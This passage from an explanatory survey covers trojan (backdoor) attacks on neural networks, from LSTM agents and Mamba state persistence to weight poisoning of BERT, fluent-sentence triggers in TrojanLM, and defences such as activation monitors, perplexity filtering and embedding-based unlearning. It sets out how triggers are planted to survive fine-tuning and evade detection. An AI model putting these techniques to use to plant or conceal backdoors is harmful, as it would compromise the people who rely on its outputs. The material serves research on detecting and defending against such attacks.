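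An attacker can try to make the trojan harder to set off by accident, but the agent may then miss the real trigger more often. Yang and colleagues expect attackers to accept more misses, because an agent that misbehaves during the user's own tests reveals the trojan.

Researchers have since studied triggers that could plausibly occur in an agent's surroundings. Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, trained trojaned agents in four simulated environments, three of them grid worlds. In the simplest environment, the trigger directly altered the agent's observations, and the trojaned agents walked into lava 98% of the time when it was present. Without it, they reached their goal 98% or 99% of the time, about as often as untampered agents. Triggers made from things the agent normally encounters are easier to use, because the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the data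 between the sensor and the network. These triggers could take more effort to build and were sometimes harder for the network to learn, but they still worked.

### How long the memory lasts

The 2019 experiment followed each agent only to the end of one walk, so it does not show that the change is permanent. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) put trojans in LSTM agents that play two-player games, such as simulated sumo wrestling, with a brief action by the opponent as the trigger. They describe an LSTM's memory as limited to hundreds of steps and gradually decaying, so they trained the victim to lose quickly once triggered, before it could forget. Most games ended within 60 to 70 steps. The trigger lowered the victim's winning rate by 17% to 37%, a much weaker effect than in the grid world. Further training on clean data weakened the trojan but did not remove it.

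*A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an LSTM agent whose trigger is a pattern spread over several time steps. The pattern and the resulting misbehaviour each lasted no more than 10 steps, because longer memories need a more complex network and more training. Together these studies suggest that a trigger can affect an agent for tens of steps, which is enough to ruin a short task, but they provide little evidence about agents that run for days.

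### Watching the internal states

If a few units store the attacker's goal, a defender could monitor them. Yang and colleagues propose a monitor that runs alongside the agent and warns the user or resets the LSTM's internal states if they drift into unusual ranges. Their manual test suggests that a reset could restore the user's goal without harming navigation, if the defender knows which units to reset. Clearing the whole memory would also erase the agent's record of where it has been.

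They doubt, however, that a lasting response proves tampering, since LSTMs are designed to remember information for a long time. Their own clean agent showed no such response, but they expect that some arrangements of holes would produce one in a clean agent, for example when it has to make a long U-turn to get out of a dead end. They also noticed that trojaned agents seemed to use more units to store information, which might be visible in the distribution of the weights, but they did not build a detector on either idea.

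Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested a monitor on a convolutional network rather than an LSTM. The agent crossed a grid with lava, and the trigger was a cross-shaped arrangement of lava squares. They trained simple classifiers on the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 episodes without triggers, so the defender did not need to know what the trigger looked like. The classifiers detected up to 92% of episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without it.

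A 3% false alarm rate is a serious problem when triggers are rare. If one episode in 1,000 contained a trigger, the monitor would raise about 30 false alarms for every real one. That might be acceptable if an alarm only makes the agent pause, but less so if it makes a car hand control to its driver. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) adds that this kind of detector leaves the trojan in place. Its method looks for drift in the agent's behaviour and does not require retraining.

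The LSTM monitor that Yang and colleagues proposed has a harder task in one respect than Vyas and colleagues' classifiers, which detect unusual activity while the trigger is visible. An LSTM trojan may stay active long after the trigger has gone, so the monitor would have to detect either the initial change in the LSTM's state or the changed state later, when it might look like an ordinary memory.

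### From grids to text

Yang and colleagues believed the same threat applied to text, audio and video, but they tested only grid worlds. Dai and Chen's film-review classifier supports part of that conjecture, since its LSTM carried a trigger's effect through the rest of a review. That result does not show that a recurrent model writing text would keep behaving differently in the sentences after the trigger.

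New recurrent language models have made the question more relevant. Mamba, a state-space model, reads text in order and compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size. Its update is $h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t$, where $h_t$ is the state and $x_t$ represents the current token. The factor $\bar{A}_t$ depends on the current token and determines how much of the old state is kept, much like an LSTM's forget gate. In principle, a trojan could use this state to store the fact that its trigger has appeared.

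Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in State-Space Models*, predicts that a Mamba model could remember a trigger for a very long time, with the hidden behaviour appearing more than 60% of the time after 50,000 steps. This figure is theoretical, as Parmar had not yet run the experiment on a trained Mamba model. Some related tests gave no useful result because the small stand-in model lacked Mamba's input-dependent gating. The 2019 grid-world result is therefore much better evidence of persistence than anything Parmar offers for Mamba.

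Experiments that train trojans into these newer designs have mostly used images. Wu (2025), in *BadViM*, planted a trojan in Vision Mamba by making the hidden states for triggered images resemble those for the attacker's chosen class. *When Visual State Space Model Meets Backdoor Attacks* compares four image architectures and finds a Mamba-based one the least susceptible to existing attacks, though two new attacks succeeded against it. An image classifier gives one answer per picture, so neither study tests whether a changed goal persists. Slutzky and Alexander (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned*, proved that adding certain correctly labelled examples can make a state-space model fail to generalise. This poisoning attack has no trigger, so it is not a trojan.

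The closest measurements on text concern forgetting. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found short phrases that overwrite much of what an untampered Mamba model has stored. The model read a scientific abstract, sometimes followed by one of seven such phrases, then read other abstracts and answered true-or-false questions about the first. Without a phrase it answered 61.5% correctly, 11.5 points above guessing. Five of the phrases lowered its accuracy by 5.0 to 8.1 points, a large part of that margin. A transformer of the same size, trained on the same data, did not get worse overall, but it was already close to guessing. A more capable transformer scored almost perfectly with and without the phrases, which is better evidence that Mamba's recurrent memory is the cause.

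Nobody trained this weakness into the model, so it is closer to an adversarial example than to a trojan. The weakness also suggests that a persistent trojan in Mamba might be fragile, because later text could overwrite the trigger along with the rest of the model's memory.

In *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026), the same team built a detector that resembles the monitor proposed in 2019. They trained a classifier to recognise the patterns that these phrases cause in a Mamba model's internal outputs as the model processes résumés. The classifier scored 99.3% at identifying affected résumés, on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms and where 100% is perfect. The score fell to 91.6% for phrases unlike those in its training data. However, the classifier learned from labelled examples of attacks, which someone looking for an unknown trojan would not have.

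A trigger's effect can also persist in a transformer, which has no recurrent state, because a chatbot normally receives the earlier conversation again before each answer. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trojan in which a word from an earlier turn affects a later answer. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes another that depends on the number of the turn rather than on any word. Deleting the earlier turn from the history should remove Zhang and colleagues' trigger. Yang and colleagues' agent has no such history to edit, and the effect of the patch remains in its cell state after the patch has gone.

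## Rare words planted in a pretrained model's weights (2020)

Unlike the film-review classifier and the grid-walking agent, which were used without further training after being poisoned, a downloaded language model is usually fine-tuned on the user's own data first, which could erase a trojan. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) showed in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that trojans often survive this step. They altered BERT's weights so that rare strings such as "cf" and "bb" still controlled its answers after fine-tuning on clean data. One fine-tuned model gave a scornful sentence about a film a 0.10% chance of being positive, which rose to 100% when "cf" was added.

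An attacker could distribute such weights to users by posing as a mirror site for a well-known model, or by offering a version specialised for some field. Defences such as Backdoor Keyword Identification, which search training data for poisoned examples, would find nothing because the user's own data is clean.

### Why a rare word survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adjusts each weight according to how it affects the loss, and a token's embedding affects the loss only on texts that contain the token. Suppose a user fine-tunes on 10,000 reviews, of which 2,000 contain "great" and none contain "cf". Fine-tuning adjusts the embedding of "great" many times but leaves the embedding of "cf" almost exactly as the attacker set it. Some training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the data. Kurita and colleagues tried a small amount of this shrinkage, and their trojan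 still worked every time.

A rare trigger also makes the trojan less likely to activate by accident. If the trigger were "the", the model would misbehave on ordinary text and the user would soon notice. Kurita and colleagues also expected fine-tuning to overwrite a common trigger, but later evidence casts doubt on that.

A trojan can fail even when its trigger word's embedding is intact, because fine-tuning changes the layers that interpret the embedding. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (Yoo and Kwak, 2022) studied this problem in federated learning, where many users train copies of a model on their own devices and a server averages the changes. Honest users barely change a rare word's embedding, so the attacker's version passes through the averaging nearly intact. When 0.5% or 1% of the participants were attackers who poisoned only these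 embeddings, the triggers worked on 77% to 98% of test texts in the final round. A version of the attack designed to cope with changes in the other weights raised the range to 87% to 99%. The attackers rejoined the training from time to time and could renew the trojan, so this was an easier test of survival than releasing a model once and losing control of it.

### A training problem inside another

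The attacker has to choose weights that will misbehave after somebody else has trained them further. Write $\theta$ for the pretrained weights and $\text{FT}(\theta)$ for the weights after the user's fine-tuning. The user's loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}$. The poisoning loss $\mathcal{L}_P$ is low when the model gives the attacker's answer on texts that contain the trigger. Kurita and colleagues pose the attacker's problem as finding

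$$
\theta_P = \arg\min_{\theta} \, \mathcal{L}_P\big(\text{FT}(\theta)\big) = \arg\min \, \mathcal{L}_P\big(\arg\min \mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}(\theta)\big)
$$

The inner minimisation is the user's fine-tuning, which starts from $\theta$, and the outer minimisation is the attacker's choice of $\theta$. The model must also remain useful, so the attacker needs $\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}(\text{FT}(\theta_P)) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}(\text{FT}(\theta))$.

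This is a bi-level optimisation problem. Ordinary gradient descent cannot solve it directly, because the attacker would have to run fine-tuning in full to evaluate each candidate $\theta$. Kurita and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know the user's learning rate or optimiser.

The simplest approach is to train the model on poisoned data and publish it without accounting for later fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues call this baseline BadNet, after an early attack on image classifiers. Fine-tuning may overwrite the trojan, and the poisoned training may damage what the model learned in pretraining.

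The method combines two techniques, RIPPLe and Embedding Surgery. RIPPLe reduces the conflict between the attacker's goal and the user's. While the attacker trains the trojan, it penalises weights where an update that helps the user's task would weaken the trojan. An attacker who lacks the user's data can estimate those updates from a similar public dataset. Embedding Surgery gives this training a better starting point by replacing the trigger word's embedding with one like those of words that already suggest the attacker's label, such as "excellent" for a positive review.

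### Results for sentiment, toxicity and spam

Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned the altered BERT models for three tasks: labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, detecting offensive posts, and detecting spam emails. The attacker wanted the answers "positive", "not toxic" and "not spam". The sentences averaged 11 words, the posts 32 and the emails 328. Kurita and colleagues inserted one trigger word into each sentence, three into each post and 30 into each email.

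The paper's label flip rate is the same measure as the attack success rate. The clean score is accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for toxicity and spam. Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each class, then averages those scores. A perfect classifier scores 100.

An untampered BERT served as a control. Its flip rate and clean score were 4.2% and 92.9 for sentiment, 7.3% and 80.2 for toxicity, and 0.4% and 99.0 for spam. Each table cell gives a poisoned model's flip rate, then its clean score.

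| Task, and data the attacker had | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLe with Embedding Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, user's data | 100% / 91.5 | 100% / 93.1 | 100% / 92.3 |
| Sentiment, IMDB reviews | 14.5% / 83.1 | 99.8% / 92.7 | 100% / 92.2 |
| Sentiment, Yelp reviews | 100% / 90.8 | 100% / 92.4 | 100% / 92.3 |
| Sentiment, Amazon reviews | 100% / 91.4 | 100% / 92.2 | 100% / 92.4 |
| Toxicity, user's data | 99.2% / 78.3 | 100% / 79.3 | 100% / 79.3 |
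| Toxicity, Jigsaw comments | 74.2% / 81.2 | 80.4% / 79.4 | 96.7% / 80.7 |
| Toxicity, Twitter posts | 79.5% / 77.3 | 87.1% / 79.7 | 100% / 80.9 |
| Spam, user's data | 97.1% / 41.0 | 0.4% / 98.8 | 57.8% / 98.8 |
| Spam, Lingspam emails | 97.3% / 41.0 | 24.5% / 68.1 | 60.5% / 68.8 |

On sentiment and toxicity, the full method worked almost every time and lowered clean performance by at most about a point, whether or not the attacker had the user's data. The simple shortcut also reached a 100% flip rate in three of the four sentiment conditions, so the full method was often unnecessary. The trigger's position hardly mattered, as the flip rate on sentiment was 100% in each of five runs with different random positions.

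Spam was much harder to attack. The 97% for BadNet is misleading because the clean score had collapsed to 41. A filter that passed every email would score about 41 if roughly 70% of the emails were legitimate, so these models had probably stopped filtering rather than learned to respond to the trigger. With the user's data, the full method flipped 57.8% of spam and barely lowered the clean score. Without that data, it flipped 60.5%, but the clean score fell to 68.8, a drop users would notice. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the attack works less well on spam because spam contains such strong signals, such as repeated mentions of drugs or get-rich-quick schemes.

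They also tried the names of five technology companies as triggers for a positive label. With the user's data, the flip rate was again 100%, and the clean accuracy was 92%. This would be a different kind of attack, since any review that mentioned the company would set off the trojan without anyone adding an odd string to the input. A company could use it to make itself look popular.

### Faster fine-tuning weakens the trojan

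The results above come from one fine-tuning recipe. Kurita and colleagues varied it for the sentiment model they had poisoned with the user's data and both components. Changing the optimiser did not affect the flip rate, and a smaller batch size alone lowered it only to 99.7%. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005, which makes each fine-tuning step larger, cut the flip rate to 65.0%.

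They then combined the higher learning rate with the smaller batches. An untampered model had a flip rate of 6.3% under these conditions.

| Data the attacker had | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLe with Embedding Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's data | 39.5% | 50.5% | 63.1% |
| IMDB reviews | 10.3% | 29.6% | 52.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 25.5% | 14.3% | 50.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 14.7% | 10.3% | 55.8% |

Embedding Surgery made the most difference here. When the attacker had only Yelp or Amazon reviews, RIPPLe without it did worse than the simple shortcut. Embedding Surgery without further poisoning reached only 30% to 39%, so both components seem necessary. The toxicity trojan was more durable, and the full method still flipped 82% to 100% of offensive posts.

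Kurita and colleagues suggest that users could protect themselves by fine-tuning with a learning rate close to the point where training breaks down. With BERT, this lowered the untampered model's accuracy on sentiment by only two points, from 92.9% to 90.9%, but half or more of the negative sentences still flipped. With XLNet, another pretrained model, it weakened the trojan more but also reduced accuracy more. The full method's flip rates fell from 99% or more to between 28% and 40%, while the untampered model's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 85.4%.

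### Plotting every word's flip rate against its frequency

Users can compare a downloaded file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the publisher lists. This shows whether someone altered the file along the way, but it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker. Kurita and colleagues therefore propose a test of the model itself.

The defender tests every word in the vocabulary as a possible trigger by inserting it into a sample of texts and measuring its label flip rate. The defender then plots that rate against the word's frequency in a large collection of ordinary writing. Words like "wonderful" might flip some labels because of their meaning, but they are fairly common. A very rare word that flips nearly every label is suspicious. In the plots for sentiment and toxicity, the planted words clustered together, well away from other rare words.

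BERT has about 30,500 tokens in its vocabulary, so a test on 100 sentences would take about three million classifications, which is practical for a model of that size. The defender needs no poisoned data and no guess about the trigger. (Another approach is to filter incoming text for words that look out of place, which leaves the trojan in the model.)

The planted words were harder to pick out on the plot when the trojan was weaker, as with spam, where they had lower flip rates. Kurita and colleagues judged the separation by eye and didn't set a threshold, so they gave no false alarm rate for clean models. They also expected triggers made of several words to need better defences.

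### Word pairs and deeper layers

Li, Song and colleagues (2021) built such a trigger in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*. They trained BERT to respond to two rare words together and to ignore either one alone, so a plot of single words shows nothing unusual. Testing every pair would mean trying about 466 million combinations from BERT's vocabulary, each on many texts.

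Li and colleagues also tried to make the trojan harder to remove by fine-tuning, which mostly changes the upper layers of a network, those nearest the output. Earlier attacks computed the poisoning loss from the final output, which put most of the trojan in those layers. Their method computed a loss at every layer, so that the lower layers learned to react to the trigger too. After fine-tuning, the lower layers still reacted strongly, while the effect had started to fade in the top few layers.

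Li and colleagues tested sentiment models with a learning rate of 0.0001, twice the rate that had weakened Kurita and colleagues' trojan. When the attacker had the user's data, the flip rate on short film-review sentences was 12.0% for BadNet, 18.0% for RIPPLe and 56.5% for the layerwise method, compared with 8.9% for an untampered model. The word-pair version of the layerwise method reached 54.5%. The lead over RIPPLe is probably overstated, because Li and colleagues left out Embedding Surgery, which had helped most under fast fine-tuning. The layerwise method's clean accuracy was three points below the untampered model's with single-word triggers and about five points below with word pairs.

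The attack was weaker on full-length IMDB reviews. A single trigger flipped 15.0% of them when the attacker had only the short sentences to train on, and ten triggers flipped 55.7%. On Enron spam, word pairs worked better than single words (72.4% against 48.4%) when the attacker had the user's data. Li and colleagues suggest that the model has to learn a connection between the two words, which fine-tuning does not easily erase.

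### Trojans tied to no single task

An attacker who publishes a general-purpose model may not know whether users will train it to sort spam or to find people's names in news stories. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) therefore tied the trigger to an internal vector rather than a label. BERT summarises each text in one vector, which a user's classifier learns to turn into an answer. Their trojaned model produces the same fixed vector for any text containing the trigger, so these texts tend to get the same answer whatever they are about. The attacker can't predict that answer, but using several triggers with different vectors makes it more likely that one of them gives the answer the attacker wants. A set of eight triggers reached, on average, 90% and 95% of the classes in two four-class tasks, but 68% in a nine-class task.

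Shen, Ji and colleagues measured how many copies of a trigger their own method and Kurita and colleagues' older one needed to change the model's answer. Both needed one copy on the film-review sentences that the older method had trained on. On Twitter posts, a different task, the newer method needed 1.14 copies on average and the older one needed 6.27. Spam detection was again harder to attack, and even the newer method needed about five copies in an Enron email.

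Their experiments also challenge the usual explanation of why rare words work as triggers. They planted nine ordinary words as triggers and fine-tuned the model on 8,000 Amazon reviews. "The" occurred 40,124 times in those reviews, yet it needed only 1.72 extra copies on average to work as a trigger. "Useful" occurred 128 times and needed 3.46. Fine-tuning did weaken triggers that mattered to the user's task, so "great" needed 8.40 copies and "bad" needed 14.8. A trigger therefore seems to survive when fine-tuning does little to change how the model uses the word, which is true of rare strings and also of common words that have no bearing on the task.

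A second experiment swapped embeddings between models to locate the trojan. Replacing the trojaned model's embeddings with those of an untampered model barely changed its output on triggered texts, and putting the trojaned embeddings into an untampered model did not transfer the trojan. The trojan in this attack was therefore in the transformer layers. It cannot have lasted because one row of the embedding table survived. Kurita and colleagues' trojan may depend more on embeddings, since they deliberately rewrote the trigger's embedding. A rare trigger is still less likely to go off by accident. The usual number of "the"s in a review did not set off the trojan, but a trigger that depends on exceeding some number of common words could easily go off in a long text.

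Enough fine-tuning removed the trojan. Most triggers began to weaken when the user fine-tuned on about 128,000 examples, and at 512,000 the attack no longer worked. Repeating the same examples for 25 passes did not have this effect. Most of the classification datasets that Shen, Ji and colleagues checked on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, had fewer than 100,000 examples. They also uploaded a clearly labelled trojaned model to the site without difficulty, and Hugging Face confirmed that the threat was serious. Trojans in much larger language models have also survived safety training, although that differs considerably from fine-tuning a classifier.

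Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BadPre*, took a cruder approach to the same problem. BERT learns in pretraining by guessing missing words, and they taught it to guess random words when a trigger was present. After they fine-tuned it for ten tasks, its scores without triggers stayed within about 1% of a clean model's on eight of them, and the largest relative drop was 7.7%, on a small test of logical inference. With a trigger, accuracy on film-review sentences fell from 92.20% to 51.26%, and the score for finding names in news text from 87.95 to 40.94.

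Chen and colleagues describe their attack as untargeted, meaning that it causes wrong answers without aiming for a particular one. On at least one task, however, the triggered model probably gave the same answer every time. When asked whether two sentences meant the same thing, it never correctly recognised a match, and its accuracy was 31.62%, which is what one would expect if it always answered "no". An attacker who could try out the finished model might learn which answer to expect and exploit it.

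### Backdoor Token Unlearning

*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that uses embeddings to find triggers when a user has a sound pretrained model but suspects that someone has poisoned the fine-tuning data. The user first trains only the embedding table on the suspect data, with the rest of the network frozen. A trigger predicts the attacker's label almost perfectly, so its embedding changes faster than most. The gap between trigger tokens and others was nearly ten times as large as when the whole network was trained, probably because the frozen layers couldn't learn any of the association.

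Jiang and colleagues run three rounds of this and collect the tokens that moved furthest. In each suspect embedding, they overwrite only the entries that changed unusually, using values from the padding token, a meaningless filler. They then fine-tune the model briefly on clean data, which repairs any damage. The table shows attack success rates on BERT before and after the defence. The basic experiments used 10% poisoning.

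| Trigger | Film-review sentences | Offensive posts | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% → 5.97% | 100% → 4.04% | 100% → 0.83% |
| Sentence | 100% → 5.50% | 100% → 5.17% | 100% → 1.58% |
| Writing style | 54.72% → 6.79% | 52.33% → 5.33% | 73.72% → 11.47% |
| Grammatical structure | 90.46% → 24.36% | 97.61% → 12.77% | 100% → 37.39% |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.7 points. For rare-word and sentence triggers, little or none of the trojan can remain, since Kurita and colleagues' untampered BERT had a flip rate of 4.2% on the same film-review sentences. Backdoor Keyword Identification, designed for LSTMs, left the sentence trigger working 97.48% of the time in this test. When Jiang and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate to 0.7%, the sentence trigger still worked 92.37% of the time without a defence. Their defence reduced this to 7.36%, while the best of the six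 others reduced it to 38.27%.

The method works less well when the trigger is a grammatical structure, which has no fixed words. It still helps, because such sentences tend to share words like "when" and "if". On news topics, an older defence that groups training examples by their internal representations cut the grammatical trigger's success rate to 3.87%, but it also lowered accuracy by more than three points.

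Jiang and colleagues conclude that trojans depend heavily on the embeddings of their trigger tokens, which seems to contradict Shen, Ji and colleagues. One of their comparisons suggests how both could be right. The sentence trigger still worked 99.88% of the time when they replaced the suspect embeddings with the original ones from the untampered pretrained model, but only 4.91% of the time when they used the padding token's embedding instead. The later layers had evidently learned to detect the words from their ordinary embeddings. The defence therefore works by preventing the model from detecting the trigger, rather than by undoing a change to its embedding.

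A search for words whose embeddings moved during fine-tuning would probably miss Kurita and colleagues' trojan. The trojan is already in the weights when the user downloads them, and the user's clean data does not contain the trigger, so fine-tuning would hardly move the trigger's embedding.

The results on other models were mixed. With a sentence trigger, the remaining success rate was 5.17% for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, but 19.71% for RoBERTa and 25.78% for GPT-2, which are older and smaller. All of these tests involved classifying film-review sentences, and Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the method would work on more advanced language models.

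## Trigger words inside fluent sentences (2020)

A rare string like "cf" can survive fine-tuning, but it looks out of place in ordinary writing, so a person or a program that measures how probable a text is may notice it. *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced TrojanLM, an attack that avoids this problem by using ordinary words as triggers and a language model to write a sentence around them that suits the surrounding text. The attacker publishes an altered pretrained model, as in Kurita and colleagues' attack, and the user adds a small classifier and fine-tunes.

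### How a perplexity filter works

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, describe a filter that deletes suspicious words from each text before the model reads it. The defender needs neither the training data nor any knowledge of the trigger. ONION relies on a second, trusted language model (GPT-2) to compute the perplexity of the text:

$$
\text{PPL}(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)
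$$

A text has a perplexity of 50 if every word in it has a probability of 1 in 50. ONION computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole text, then the perplexity $p_i$ of the text without word $i$. The word's suspicion score is $f_i = p_0 - p_i$, and the filter deletes every word that scores above a threshold. The defender uses clean texts to find the lowest threshold that doesn't hurt accuracy.

The example below uses invented perplexities for two published sentences. The trigger in the first is "cf", and in the second it is "Alice" and "Bob" together.

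| Text | Word deleted | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I really love cf this 3D movie. | cf | 420 | 70 | 350 |
| | really | 420 | 435 | −15 |
| | 3D | 420 | 390 | 30 |
| Alice's boyfriend Bob is a great fit for this series. | Alice's | 60 | 75 | −15 |
| | Bob | 60 | 52 | 8 |

With a threshold of 50, the filter would delete only "cf". It would keep the names because the second sentence reads about as well without them.

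Real scores don't always separate triggers from harmless words. In Qi, Chen and colleagues' published examples, the planted string "mb" scored 86.88, while the harmless word "soccer" in another sentence scored 86.90. The filter deleted an average of 0.63 words from each clean film-review sentence, though this lowered a trojaned BERT's accuracy by only about one point. It removed the trigger from 690 of 912 sentences containing a rare-word trigger, and the attack still succeeded on 18% of those 690. The attack succeeded on all 222 sentences where the filter missed the trigger.

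### Results on toxic comments

Zhang and colleagues' first task was detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia. The user fine-tuned BERT or XLNet on 159,571 comments and tested it on 63,978. The attacker wanted the model to classify either harmless comments as toxic or toxic ones as harmless.

They measured ordinary performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Apart from ties, it is the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher toxicity score $s$ than a random harmless one:

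$$
\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{toxic}}) > s(x_{\text{harmless}})\big)
$$

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC suits this task better than accuracy because only about 10% of the comments were toxic. A classifier that labeled every comment harmless would be about 90% accurate, but its AUC would be 0.5.

Classifiers built on untampered models had an AUC of 0.984, and those built on trojaned models had between 0.979 and 0.983. (The paper's text reports 0.981 throughout, but its results for fully fine-tuned BERT include 0.979.) Across 800 triggered comments per setting, the attack succeeded between 86% and 99% of the time. Training the whole network instead of only the added classifier lowered the success rate by at most about four percentage points. An attacker who had only Twitter posts still succeeded 90% to 97% of the time on the Wikipedia comments.

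Zhang and colleagues also trained trojans by inserting the same trigger words at random places in the text. The table compares the two attacks on BERT when the user trained only the classifier.

| Attacker's aim | Trigger | Words in a fitting sentence | Words inserted at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless comment looks toxic | One noun | 99.3% | 49.0% |
| | Noun and verb | 94.8% | 93.0% |
| | Noun and adjective | 94.5% | 82.3% |
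| Toxic comment looks harmless | One noun | 98.5% | 71.0% |
| | Noun and verb | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| | Noun and adjective | 97.3% | 97.8% |

They conclude that random insertion is much less effective, but their results clearly support this only for single nouns. With word pairs, the two methods were about equal in three of the four cases. They suggest that the surrounding sentence amplifies the trigger, but the single-noun models may instead have partly learned to recognise machine-written sentences that interrupt a comment. They did not report a test using sentences that fit the comment but lacked the noun, which could have separated these explanations.

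They also did not report how an untampered classifier handles the triggered comments. The closest they came to a control was asking people whether the added sentence changed their judgement of a comment. It did 16% of the time, so a change of meaning probably accounts for only a small part of the attack's success.

### Question answering and text completion

In the second task, the model read a paragraph and picked out the words that answered a question. The attack counted as successful if the answer came from inside the planted sentence. It succeeded 83% to 93% of the time with BERT and 79% to 97% with XLNet. Random insertion was consistently weaker, succeeding 69% to 72% of the time with BERT. On ordinary questions, the tampered BERT model's answers exactly matched the correct ones about 79% of the time, compared with 80% for an untampered model.

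The attack was much easier to notice when the attacker prepared it with questions about news stories instead of the user's Wikipedia paragraphs. It succeeded at least 95.8% of the time, but exact matches on ordinary questions fell to between 58% and 59%, so a user who compared the model with others would probably reject it.

The third task was text completion with GPT-2, where the attacker wanted abusive continuations. When the user did not fine-tune the language model's own weights, 94% to 97% of continuations were toxic after a triggered prompt, compared with 3% to 4% after an ordinary one. Fine-tuning the whole model reduced these rates to between 74% and 80% with the trigger and about 0.5% without it. With random insertion, 47% to 70% of continuations after a triggered prompt were toxic under the same fine-tuning. An automatic classifier scored the continuations. People judged 93% of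 those it flagged, and 2% of the others, to be toxic.

### Requiring two words at once

A trigger that is an ordinary word could appear in a normal comment and set off the trojan by accident. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by combining words logically, for example by requiring both "clear" and "potato" to appear. Suppose 1% of comments contain one trigger word and 2% contain the other. If the words occur independently, only 0.02% of comments, or 1 in 5,000, contain both. Words on related topics would appear together more often.

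Training only on texts that contain both words does not reliably teach the model this rule, because nothing penalises it for responding to part of the trigger. The same was true of Yang, Lin and colleagues' trigger sentences.

The experiments confirm this. When comments contained only one of the two trigger words, trojaned XLNet models classified 20–23% of them correctly, and BERT models 56–57%. Zhang and colleagues then added training examples that contained one trigger word and kept their normal labels. Accuracy on comments with one trigger word rose to 98–99% for XLNet and 94% for BERT. For text completion, the share of toxic continuations after a prompt with one trigger word fell from 55–66% to 4–9%.

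A more complicated rule, "exclusive or", worked less well. The trojan should activate when exactly one of the trigger words is present and stay inactive when both are. BERT learned this quite well when the attack aimed to make harmless comments look toxic, with about 86% success and at least 98% accuracy on comments with both words. When the aim was to hide toxic comments, success was 94%, but the model correctly classified only 44% to 46% of comments with both words. In question answering, the attack succeeded less than half the time.

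### How natural the sentences looked

Zhang and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate sentences from 1 to 5. Their generated sentences averaged 3.84 for fluency, compared with 3.77 for genuine sentences from the web and 2.81 for genuine sentences with words randomly inserted, deleted or changed. The generated sentences scored 3.54 for how well they followed from the sentence before, compared with 2.98 for the genuine ones.

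Readers may still be able to spot the trigger. The ratings came from only 20 pairs of sentences and varied widely, and nobody asked the workers to look for anything suspicious. Real text also scored worse for context than machine-written text, which suggests that the workers were rewarding something like predictability. Some of the published examples are grammatical but absurd. In a paragraph about American football uniforms, the planted sentence has a team executive waiting to see "the potato in the uniform". A careful reader would notice that, but a perplexity filter might find no single word to delete.

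Qi, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ONION has difficulty with sentences written to fit their context, but neither they nor Zhang and colleagues published a test of it on TrojanLM. Zhang and colleagues adapted two defences from image research. The first mixes each incoming text with clean ones and checks whether the classifier's answer stays unusually confident, as it would if a trigger dominated the mixture. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, this defence detected 66% to 95% of randomly inserted triggers on BERT, but only 6% to 71% of those in fitting sentences. On XLNet, however, the fitting sentences were easier to detect in four of six cases.

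The second defence searched the model for an embedding that would produce the attacker's answer, then listed the words closest to it. For BERT comment classifiers, the ten closest words included 75% to 81% of the trigger words when the attacker inserted them at random, and 19% to 31% when the attacker put them in sentences that fit the text. These figures are rough because the study used only 12 triggers. In the other two tasks, the search found almost none of the trigger words from fitting sentences.

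In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) object that TrojanLM still repeats the same trigger words, which Backdoor Keyword Identification could find. That would help only a defender who has the poisoned data. A defender might have it if, for example, the attacker poisoned the user's fine-tuning data instead of the pretrained model. When Zhang and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data for GPT-2, the model produced toxic continuations 60% to 73% of the time after full fine-tuning.

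### Triggers with no fixed words

Later attacks used no fixed trigger words. Some rewrote a whole text in a particular style, such as that of the Bible, much as a colour filter changes a whole photograph. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* that such a trigger evades defences that look for words closely linked to errors, because each text is paraphrased differently.

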